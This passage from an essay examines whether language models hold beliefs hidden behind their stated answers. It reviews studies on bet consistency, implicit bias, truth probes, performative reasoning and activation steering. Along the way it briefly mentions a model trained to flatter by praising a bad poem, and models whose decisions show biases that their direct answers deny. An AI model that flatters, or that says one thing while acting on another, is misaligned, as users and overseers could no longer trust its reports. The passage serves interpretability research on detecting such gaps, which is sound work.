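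A Muscovite in 1937 had also learned which answers were safe, but he could still tell himself what he thought of the purges. It is much harder to say what would count as private acceptance in a language model.

### Weights and activations

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that, roughly, a neural network's standing attitudes are in its weights and its occurrent ones are in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A model's weights contain whatever leads it to name Paris as the capital of France, even while nobody is using the model. When someone asks about France, that information affects the activations.

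The mapping needs a qualification for what a model picks up during a conversation. Suppose a user mentions that her sister lives in Lyon, spends an hour asking about her tax return, and then asks where the two of them could meet. The model suggests Lyon. Its weights are the same for every user, so they cannot contain this fact. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that as the network processes each word, it stores some of its activations, which later steps can look up and use. The information about the sister was therefore in stored activations throughout the discussion of tax, even though the model was not using it. If that was a belief, it was a standing belief outside the weights.

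### Do models believe anything?

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it fundamentally only predicts sequences. He thought that even a simple question-answering system built on such a model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that if models have any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a model believes at most that "Louisiana" tends to follow "New Orleans is in", and has no beliefs about the city itself.

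Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped our ancestors survive. In the same way, a model might track the truth because that helps it predict text. If a story says a woman bought 17 chairs at £24 each, a model will predict the total better by multiplying than by recalling which numbers usually appear in such stories. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have none.

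Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects the reductionist reading of his earlier paper and prefers to ask how we should use words such as "know". He finds the bare model less interesting than a conversational agent, which builds a reply by repeatedly sampling words from the model's predictions and then waits for the user's next message.

Simon Goldstein has defended the view that AI systems can have beliefs, in papers with two different co-authors. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine models' internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, consider *language agents*, which combine a model with a memory and a program for making plans. Their main example is a simulated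 town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent has a file of sentences about what it has observed, and the model uses the relevant ones to write a plan for the day. One agent, which started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

Dennett's observer could easily predict this agent by assuming that it wanted a party and believed certain things about its neighbours. Most dispositionalists would also count it as a believer, and representationalists could point to the sentences in its file, which resemble a core library of stored beliefs. Schwitzgebel is an exception among dispositionalists, because he counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of the pattern for belief. If language agents are not conscious, they are in-between cases at best on his account.

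Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-belief" to discuss belief-like states without first settling whether models have minds. We can use the term here too, since even a quasi-belief might guide what a system does while the system denies having it.

### Who or what is the believer?

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a mushroom is edible and another that it is poisonous. A single believer behind both conversations would have contradicted itself, but if each conversation has its own believer, the two merely disagree, as two people might.

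Chalmers identifies the believer we talk to with the conversation thread, even if the company switches to a different model partway through. He rejects the view that we are talking to the model itself, meaning the abstract function that its design and weights define, because that function does not change during a conversation and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. He also rejects the hardware, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, while each machine handles many other conversations.

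Beckmann and Butlin think that such a switch would bring in a new mind, because the second model cannot use the first one's stored activations and has to compute its own from the transcript. They illustrate this with an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the new line began, and it steered the line towards that word. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it might steer the line towards "habit" instead.

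A model's character can also change within a single conversation. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) used a conversation in which questions about a model's own experience gradually led it to say that it was conscious. Beckmann and Butlin edited the activations that a model had stored from its own replies in this conversation, without changing the text, and then asked it ten times who it was. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a "language model". They take seriously the idea that the beliefs belong to such a character, or *persona*. If so, one conversation could involve two believers in succession, and the same believer could also appear in many conversations.

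To find a conflict between words and conduct, we have to compare what a believer says with what that same believer does. If a model poisons someone's tea while playing a villain, and says as a helpful assistant that poisoning is wrong, we should not conclude that the assistant has a hidden belief.

### What would assent be for a model?

A single answer is weak evidence of assent. Chatbots usually select each word partly at random, so a model that outputs "yes" once might output "no" if asked again. It might also be following an instruction to play a part, and saying a line as part of a role is not assenting to it.

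If a model gives the same answer to ninety-eight of a hundred differently worded versions of a question, the answer does not depend on one particular wording. But the model may still give that answer because training rewarded it, whether or not the model believes it. For example, a model that has learned to flatter people may praise a bad poem every time it is asked.

We could instead consider the character that training produces. Beckmann and Butlin describe research suggesting that the second phase of training makes the helpful assistant the model's default persona. On this view, a model assents to a statement when the assistant affirms it in its own voice. This criterion is the closest of the three to ordinary assent because it excludes role-play. It works best combined with the second criterion, so that we look for what the assistant affirms consistently, in many neutral wordings and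 with room to reason first.

It is still hard to tell whether an assistant is sincere. When the mother says that her son does not smoke, we call her sincere because she also accepts this inwardly. Developers shape an assistant's statements directly, so we cannot assume that it inwardly accepts what it says. The best behavioural check is whether its decisions fit its statements.

Assent also requires understanding, and part of understanding assertion is knowing that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models for this understanding using Moore's paradox, with sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", spoken by someone called Robin. Overall, the models, like people, rated these sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions. The models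 accepted the sentences much more often when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding the rest as a comment.

The researchers then asked each model what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, what situation she might be in if she said the odd sentence. The two sets of answers often did not match. For example, many models indicated that Robin would not say the sentence if she had good evidence for something but believed the opposite, yet they rated that situation as a possible explanation when told that she had said it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know that sentences like these are odd but have not learned what assertion requires of a speaker. A model could therefore avoid saying "p, but I don't believe it" without ever comparing its statements with what it believes. Because the study concerned a fictional speaker, it does not show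 whether a model's own assertions express beliefs.

### Predicting decisions from one degree of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can reveal what a model believes, because it cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used bets without assuming that the model cares about money. They asked whether its answers and decisions were all consistent with a single degree of belief.

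They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile and had to consider whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the social domain, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and had to consider whether a particular player was one.
- In the scientific domain, it read about two versions of a survey experiment and had to consider whether the first would produce the higher average result.

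Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the thing in question was, with the answer given as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. In the medical domain, one asked only whether to screen the patient. Four told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at or above a threshold, which was 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% depending on the prompt. Four offered bets on whether the patient had the disease, and four described how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

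Smolin and Wilder matched these prompts so that the same probability should determine the answers within each set. For example, a bet might gain two points if the patient is ill and lose one if not. If p is the probability of illness, the bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, so when p is above one third. A model that believes the probability is 40% should therefore accept the bet, and should also screen the patient when told to use a threshold of 33.3%.

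For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number z, between 0 and 1, to represent the model's degree of belief. They assumed that z is related to each decision in this way:

logit Pr(action) = a + b × logit(z)

Pr(action) is the probability that the model takes the action, such as recommending screening. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so the logit of 0.2 is the logarithm of 0.2/0.8. Each prompt has its own a and b, and b must be positive so that a higher degree of belief makes the action more likely. If a is 4.4 and b is 2, the model recommends screening about 18% of the time when z is 0.05, half the time when z is 0.1, and about 84% of the time when z is 0.2. A larger b would make the change more abrupt, and a different a would shift the value of z at which it happens.

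The main test was to predict answers that had not been used to infer z. Smolin and Wilder first estimated a and b from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even when the researchers had estimated the relationship from other domains and other ways of framing the decision.

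Weaker models were much less predictable. Their decisions tended to follow z only loosely and were more affected by wording. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about probability. The strongest models came close to switching at a single threshold, mostly the one in the instructions.

Stated probabilities measured z well. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. They had scaled z so that stated probabilities would match it on average, but this did not guarantee the result, because the decisions could still have followed something else.

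### What the predictions can rule out

If capable models generally said one thing and acted on another, their stated probabilities would not predict their decisions this well. If the mother were given similar prompts about her son and many other teenagers, her stated probabilities might roughly match her bets on the other teenagers. But she might say there is a 2% chance that her own son smokes, then accept a bet worth taking only if the chance is above one third. No single z would fit both answers about her son. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers for each case, which could have represented a stated belief and a separate one that guides action, but it predicted the models' answers no better.

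The strongest model's switching thresholds count against a constant gap between the probability it stated and the probability it acted on. If a model always stated half the probability it acted on, then when the prompt said to act at 10%, it would switch at a stated probability of about 5%. The strongest model switched close to the instructed figure. Good predictions alone would not exclude such a gap, because the fitted a and b could compensate for it.

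However, the study covers only some kinds of conduct. All 16 prompts told the model to reason before answering, so the study compares considered statements with considered decisions. Juliet's decisions might also match her statements if every question gave her time to think. Developers also have little reason to train a model to deny, for example, that a patient has kidney disease, so these topics are unlikely to reveal a conflict between what a model believes and what training rewarded it for saying.

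The method also could not detect a belief that affected none of the answers. Suppose a model had two conflicting representations of whether a player was the werewolf, and only one influenced the 16 answers. Then z would describe that one accurately and omit the other. Smolin and Wilder checked whether the decisions carried information about the correct answer that z had missed, and found very little in capable models. This check might have exposed hidden knowledge, but only if that knowledge affected some of the decisions.

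Another of their experiments is relevant to whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then state a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which reasoning came before them. The same model can therefore reach different degrees of belief from the same evidence in different conversations. This is a reason to attribute some beliefs to a conversation and not to the model as a whole, and to suspect that the model formed them only when asked. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, so the conversations also had a good deal in common.

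### Biased associations behind unbiased answers

The evidence of a gap is better on subjects where training strongly favours certain answers. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with tests that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, passes easily. GPT-4 rejects statements such as "women are bad at managing people". When a question invites a stereotype but gives too little information to answer, it correctly answers 98% of the time that the information is insufficient.

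The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test. They gave a model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and told it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of wedding-related words that get "Julia", plus the share of office-related words that get "Ben", minus 1. If three of seven wedding words get "Julia" and six of seven office words get "Ben", the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29. A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias.

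Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models. In one reply, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports a similar contrast in other models, which showed very little stereotyping on direct tests and a good deal on indirect ones.

The models also made biased decisions. Bai and colleagues had them write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decide who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models tended to give management to Ben. These decisions were generally less biased than the word associations. For GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. But the model did both tasks in the same reply for this comparison, so its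 list of words may have influenced its decision. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the same kind of test to medical choices and found that about 66% of valid decisions followed the discriminatory pattern, compared with an average of 50% for an unbiased model.

These results show that direct questions can miss a bias that affects what a model does, but not that the model believes women are worse managers. The word test requires a name for every word and does not allow answers such as "neither". A person filling in such a list might write "Ben" after "office" just because the pairing was familiar. The workshop question also requires a choice between two people, perhaps with little else to go on, so a weak association could decide the answer. Bai and colleagues say that measuring something indirectly does not show whether it is conscious or unconscious, in models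 or in people.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models to see whether reasoning before answering changed the scores. The table shows average scores across 15 stereotypes.

| Models tested | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | 0.41 | 0.13 |
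| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic scores fell by more than two thirds, although the OpenAI figures come from two different models. If they fell because reasoning lets a model's considered beliefs override its associations, reasoning should weaken other associations too. Apsel and Jones therefore tried words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but often appears near unpleasant words such as "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations to a similar degree. It also made hardly any difference to associations with skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have so many other uses. One explanation is that reasoning helps some models recognise a test for stereotypes, and that training has taught them to give balanced answers to such tests.

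Combining the two kinds of study would show more clearly whether a model has a belief about Julia and Ben. Researchers could give it full profiles of pairs of equally qualified men and women, ask how likely it is that the woman's management workshop will get the better reviews, and offer it bets at various odds. If it says 50% and bets accordingly but still picks Ben when it has to choose, a familiar association is probably breaking a tie between candidates it rates equally. If it says 50% but consistently turns down bets on the women that it accepts on the men, its behaviour fits a belief that contradicts its stated estimate. The evidence for such a belief would be stronger if good reviews of the women's earlier workshops changed its bets.

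## What do readings of a model's internal activations show?

If a model gave women an even chance and then bet against them, researchers would face the same conflict between words and conduct that Juliet's students do. But researchers who have a copy of the model can also record all of its activations between the question and the answer, which nobody can do with Juliet's neurons. This gives them thousands of numbers for every token, and they have to work out whether any represent something the model takes to be true.

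The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations alone, without access to the text. To build a probe for truth, researchers run many true and false statements through the model and look for a weighted sum of activations that tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones. Then they test it on new statements. Most researchers keep their probes as simple as a weighted sum because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself instead of detecting one the model had computed.

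The standard measure of a probe's success is the AUC ("area under the curve"). For a truth probe, this is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would leave the AUC unchanged.

### A model that always answers yes

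Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested a small model with about 0.6 billion weights on simple logic. In each of 1,200 trials, they gave it some premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half the conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one in a single respect, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time.

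The researchers then trained a probe on activations from the middle of the network, using 29 of the test's 30 forms of argument, and tried it on the one left out. They repeated this for each form. The probe's AUC was 0.964, and it classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly.

Some of this success had little to do with logic. Many of the invalid conclusions sound odd even to someone who has not read the premises, and when the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817. But some invalid conclusions only swapped who did what to whom, like "Ben hired Ann" in place of "Ann hired Ben". On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model had evidently done some of the reasoning.

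Villuri and colleagues also looked at the scores that determined the model's answer. A model's probability for each token comes from a score, and here the answer depended on whether YES or NO scored higher. The difference between the two scores, which the researchers call the margin, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. Because the scores behind the answer also carried information about validity, the results may not show that the model knew which conclusions were valid and did not say so.

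A model's margin can separate valid from invalid conclusions well even when the model always answers YES. Suppose, for example, that the margins for three valid conclusions are 8, 7 and 5, and those for three invalid ones are 6, 4 and 3. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But all six margins are above zero, so the model says YES every time and gets half the answers right. If we subtract 4.5 from each margin, the model says YES to all three valid conclusions and only one invalid one, and gets five out of six right.

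The real margins were also all positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers moved the cut-off from zero to about 2.93, again testing each form of argument with a cut-off chosen from the other forms. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well. So did putting four worked examples in the prompt, which brought the average margin almost exactly to zero without changing the order of the margins much.

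The model scored conclusions that followed higher than those that did not, but its threshold for answering YES was so low that it said YES to almost all of them. Nothing suggests that it had learned to hide its verdicts to please people, because a version from before the second phase of training had the same tendency to say YES. It is also doubtful that its answers amounted to assent. When the researchers asked whether the conclusion did *not* follow, it still mostly answered YES, and answering yes to both questions is not a sincere denial of anything.

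### Concealed, miscalibrated or absent

Villuri and colleagues offer three diagnoses for a model whose answers are no better than chance. They call its verdict *miscalibrated* if the margin ranks the cases well but lies on one side of the cut-off, so moving the cut-off should repair the answers. The verdict is *concealed* if it can be recovered with a probe but not from the margin, so recovering it requires access to the activations. If both the margin and the probe fail, they call the verdict *absent*, though a failed probe shows only that no weighted sum of the activations reveals it.

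The small model's verdicts were mostly miscalibrated. The concealed part was the difference between the probe's AUC and the margin's AUC, which was about 0.08 in the small model and about 0.01 in larger models.

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a corrected cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
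| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's stated answers were less accurate than the middle-sized model's, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Even the middle-sized model's activations held some information that its answers did not express. On the 82 questions that model got wrong, the probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

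To check that their method does not find hidden verdicts everywhere, the researchers devised a task in which the wording of a statement gives no clue to whether it is true. An ant moves around a grid, say three units left and then two up, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Every false statement gave the true final position of some other ant, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500. The small model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the activation probe's was 0.581, so there was little to detect. On paths of two or three moves, they were 0.587 and 0.704. The model had apparently kept partial track of the ant, and its activations revealed more of this than its answer scores did.

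One failure fits none of the three diagnoses. When the researchers asked for the letter B if a conclusion followed and A if it didn't, the middle-sized model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which is almost perfectly backwards. The model had distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letters to them.

### Facts a model can recognise but not produce

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain every gap between the information in a model's activations and its answers. In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a fact by taking pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and counting how often the correct one scored higher. They scored the answers first by the probabilities the model gave them, then by readings of its activations. Moving a cut-off changes neither ranking. Yet across three models, measured knowledge was about 40% higher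 on average with the activation scores than with the probabilities. For some questions, the activation scores ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in a thousand attempts.

When a model can pick out a right answer but cannot produce it, the failure resembles ordinary trouble with recall and is quite different from denying the answer. Kate, in her panic, could not remember when Elizabeth died, but she might have picked 1603 from a list.

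The size of such gaps also depends on what the probe has learned. A probe trained on answers marked right and wrong can learn signs of correctness that have nothing to do with the model's own view. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as the activations did. For the middle-sized model, the text features did much better, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

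Other recent work also suggests that much of what probes find can be learned without reading a model's activations. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, examined probes for a model's mistakes and found that controlling for the confidence of the model's output removed an average of 60.3% of their signal across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding activations to information from the output raised the AUC by 0.0016 to 0.0596. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether answers would be correct at most about three percentage points better than features of the question did.

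The best evidence on the other side comes from *Revealing economic facts* (2025). A weighted sum of activations, fitted to a few dozen known figures, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the model did in words, especially for less common statistics. This held for models of 1 to 70 billion weights, including one that reasoned at length before answering. But the models may not have represented the statistics themselves. Scientists can estimate past rainfall from the widths of tree rings, though trees have no beliefs about rainfall. Similarly, a model's activations for a district's name may reflect the district's industries and housing, and the fitted formula may combine these into an income figure that the model never computed.

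### Answers that come before the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early one can predict the answer. They stopped two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, at many points in their reasoning and tried three methods at each. They applied a probe to the activations so far, prompted the model to answer at once, and had another model check whether the written reasoning had reached a conclusion.

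On questions that mostly tested recall, the probe and the forced answer usually matched the final choice from the start, well before the written reasoning revealed it. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times, while the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% throughout. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began close to chance and improved at similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1, so the written steps seem to have helped the model reach its answer.

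Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions performative, but not all of it was, since moments of doubt or sudden realisation were about half as common per step when the probe was confident from beginning to end. However, these moments did not reliably occur near changes in the probe's prediction.

Predicting a model's answer with a probe does not by itself show that the model has already chosen it, since a pollster can often predict how an undecided voter will vote. The forced answers are better evidence of a choice, because they show that the model would already have given the same answer if interrupted. But they also show that the model would not have denied the answer, which makes it more like a pupil who knows the answer to a sum and writes out the working anyway.

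### Four criteria for a belief

All these experiments find information in activations, but a belief is more than information. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for counting an internal representation as belief-like.

The first is *accuracy*. What researchers read from the representation should mostly be true on subjects where they expect the model to be right, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. Accuracy is not enough, because other properties correlate with truth in any set of test sentences, such as being believed by most Westerners or being easy to verify online. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

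*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If a model represents "Paris is in France" as true, the same method should read "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. In 2022, Burns and colleagues based an influential method on a version of this requirement. Without telling their probe which statements were true, they gave the model each question once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and looked for a reading that assigned the two versions probabilities adding up to about one, with one clearly more likely than the other. The method was appealing because it might reveal a model's beliefs on subjects where nobody knew the truth. But many other properties meet the same requirement, including being true according to a particular story, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that the method also failed when they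 reworded sentences with negations.

Later researchers therefore tested negation deliberately. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements in a model's activations could differ between positive and negative statements, even when both were about cities. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues separated a general truth direction from one that also depended on whether the statement was negative.

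The cities result also bears on *uniformity*, which requires one method of reading to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein want this partly because a probe that works for cities, plants and card games could probably also be trusted on subjects where nobody can check it. They admit that a model could track the truth with a different representation for each subject, and would then have beliefs in some sense. This seems right, since it would be strange to say that Juliet had no beliefs because her brain stored her views on geography and on people differently. Uniformity is better evidence of how easily we could find a model's beliefs than of whether it has any.

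*Use*, the remaining criterion, is the most important for unacknowledged beliefs. The model must tend to rely on the representation in producing its output, as a person relies on a belief. For example, a patient's unspoken belief that her brother betrayed her would make her keep his key. If a representation has no such effects, calling it a belief explains nothing about what the model does.

### Information a model does not use

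*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gives a clear example of information that fails to meet this last criterion. The researchers had five models continue multi-step calculations; two of the five were the same model with and without extended reasoning. In some calculations, the researchers had secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for instance by multiplying it by ten or giving hours instead of minutes. A probe distinguished the altered calculations from the correct ones with an AUC above 0.98 in every model. It also detected kinds of error absent from its training data, with an AUC above 0.91.

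The models almost never expressed doubt about the earlier step. The strength of the probe's signal did not predict which of the planted errors would spoil the final answer (AUC between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance). When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the suspect step, the probe flagged 32% to 39% of cases, down from 96% to 100%, but the final answers did not improve.

The signal's failure to predict wrong answers is weaker evidence than it looks. If nearly every planted error produces a full-strength signal, the signal cannot distinguish the errors that matter from those that don't. The models also got only 13% to 31% of the untouched arithmetic problems right, so they could have gone wrong in many other ways. Better evidence that they did not use the information is that they said nothing about the errors, whereas a person who believed her last step was wrong would normally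 go back to it, or at least say so.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for information that models encode but don't use when playing games. The models faced opponents with hidden strategies, played a simple form of poker and tried to identify an impostor among the players. Probes estimated what the model could not see, such as an opponent's card, from its activations just before each move. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' own reports.

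A probe might succeed here by working out the answer from the history of the game, so the researchers gave that history directly to an equally simple predictor. The predictor did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each move, which takes little more than counting. But it was near chance at finding the best balance of moves for the two players. The probe could read this balance from the activations, so the models had done some of the calculation.

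The models made poor use of the information in their activations about their opponents' strategies. In about 95% of the repeated games, a model would have scored higher by choosing the best reply to the strategy the probe decoded from its activations. For Llama 3.1, this policy would have achieved 96% of the improvement possible for a player who knew the opponent's true strategy.

The models failed to act on what they stated about their opponents when asked, as well as on information they left unstated. This looks more like Ben's failure to use what he read about the bridge than like a failure to act on a hidden conviction. In the repeated games, the models also had to output only the letter of their move. Smolin and Wilder found a much closer fit between stated probabilities and decisions in capable models that could reason first.

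Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's readings "internal beliefs", but define these as the most accurate information a weighted sum can extract when the model chooses its move. They note that this may not be what philosophers mean by belief. Under their definition, information can count as a model's belief even if it has no effect on what the model does.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model normally recommends the umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. This is a better test than checking whether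 the model now calls the sentence false, because the advice depends on what follows from the sentence.

Sobotka and colleagues tried something similar by pushing the models' activations towards a different view of the opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' play closer to what suited that view in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, one model's play moved closer no more often than chance. The models' internal view of the opponent therefore had some influence on their play, but not much.

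The results are clearer when the models only have to give a verdict. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had models answer a question and then judge whether the proposed answer was correct. They found a direction in the activations that separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and shifted the activations along it. When the models had to reply "Yes" for correct and "No" for incorrect, each unit of shift multiplied the odds of "Yes" by about 11, while shifts in random directions had essentially no effect.

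When the models had to reply with letters instead of "Yes", the push still raised the odds of the reply meaning "correct", by a factor of 3.7 when that reply was A and 1.6 when it was B. The push therefore did more than make the models inclined to say "Yes". The direction was partly about the judgement and partly, it seems, about the word that expressed it.

Jang and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They compared a model's activations for the same answer under different instructions, such as "reply Yes or No" and "reply A or B". Because the answer stayed the same, any differences in the activations came from the instructions, and the researchers removed these differences from their probe. Before this correction, asking whether an answer was *incorrect* instead of correct lowered the probe's AUC from 0.815 to 0.650. After it, the AUC under the negative question was 0.802. When the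 negative question led a model to contradict the verdict it had given to the ordinary question, the corrected probe still agreed with that earlier verdict.

This is the best evidence so far that something inside a model stays the same while its words change. But it is evidence of failed expression, as with the voter who misreads the ballot paper. The models had no settled commitment to the opposite view and might have corrected themselves if asked more simply.

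The table applies the four criteria to the main experiments.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a conclusion is valid | High | Copes with negated conclusions | Extends to new forms of argument | Largely reaches the answer scores |
| The answer a model will give | Matches the model's answer, right or wrong | No direct evidence | Extends from easy to hard questions | Matches what the model says if interrupted |
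| An error in an earlier step | High | No direct evidence | Extends to new kinds of error | Little sign of any |
| An opponent's card or strategy | Usually better than the model's own report | Fits the evidence less well as a game goes on | A separate probe for each task | Weak |
| Whether a proposed answer is correct | Fairly high | Survives negation after correction | Similar results for logic and safety | Changing it changes the verdict |

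The last row comes closest to a belief, but giving a verdict is only one of the ways a belief is used. Someone who believes that an answer is correct will also build on it, recommend it to others and be surprised if it turns out to be wrong. To test whether a model's judgement has effects like these, researchers could push the judgement towards "correct" and see whether the model then relies on the answer in its next calculation.

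### Did the question create the answer?

Most of these probes read activations after someone has asked the model about what they measure, so they may detect a judgement that the model formed because of the question. The same problem arises when a woman says at once that there are fewer than 127 planets, and we cannot tell whether she believed it before she was asked.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how easily a later question can seem to reveal an earlier state. Two models saw ten numbered options, and a prompt told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked afterwards which they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. None of these answers could report a choice made in that particular run, because the text up to the question was identical in every run, which left the model in the same state each time. The choice arose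 only when the model had to name one. If the researcher asked again at several points in the game, the "secret" seemed to change.

When the prompt instead gave the model a secret choice, such as the number 8, the model later assigned that number about 99.9% of its answer probability, and its answer stayed the same however often Shkolnikov asked. The models could therefore keep a secret when they were given one. Shkolnikov tested the models' answers, not probe readings, but the same caution applies to probes because a question changes a model's activations before it changes its words.

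Jang and colleagues measured the effect of asking a model whether a proposed answer was correct. They read the activations at the end of the answer, before the question, and again after it. The AUC rose from 0.741 to 0.812. At first sight, most of the judgement was already present before the question, which only made it more accurate.

But an AUC of 0.741 before the question might not reflect a judgement about the answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from after a model had read a question but before it began to answer, and these probes could predict whether the answer would be correct. There was no answer yet to judge, so the probes must have been detecting something else, perhaps how familiar the subject was. A probe trained on activations from after both the question and its answer could likewise do fairly well just by detecting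 which questions were easy.

To show that a model already believed something, researchers need to read its activations while it does a task to which the belief is relevant, without asking about the belief. The studies of games and planted errors both did this. Sobotka and colleagues asked the models for a move without asking them to assess their opponents, and Goel and colleagues asked for the next step of a calculation without asking whether the last one was right. The probes' findings were therefore not the result of a direct question. Unfortunately, the information they found also had the least effect in these experiments. In the experiments where changing a representation clearly changed the model's verdict, the researchers had just asked for that verdict.

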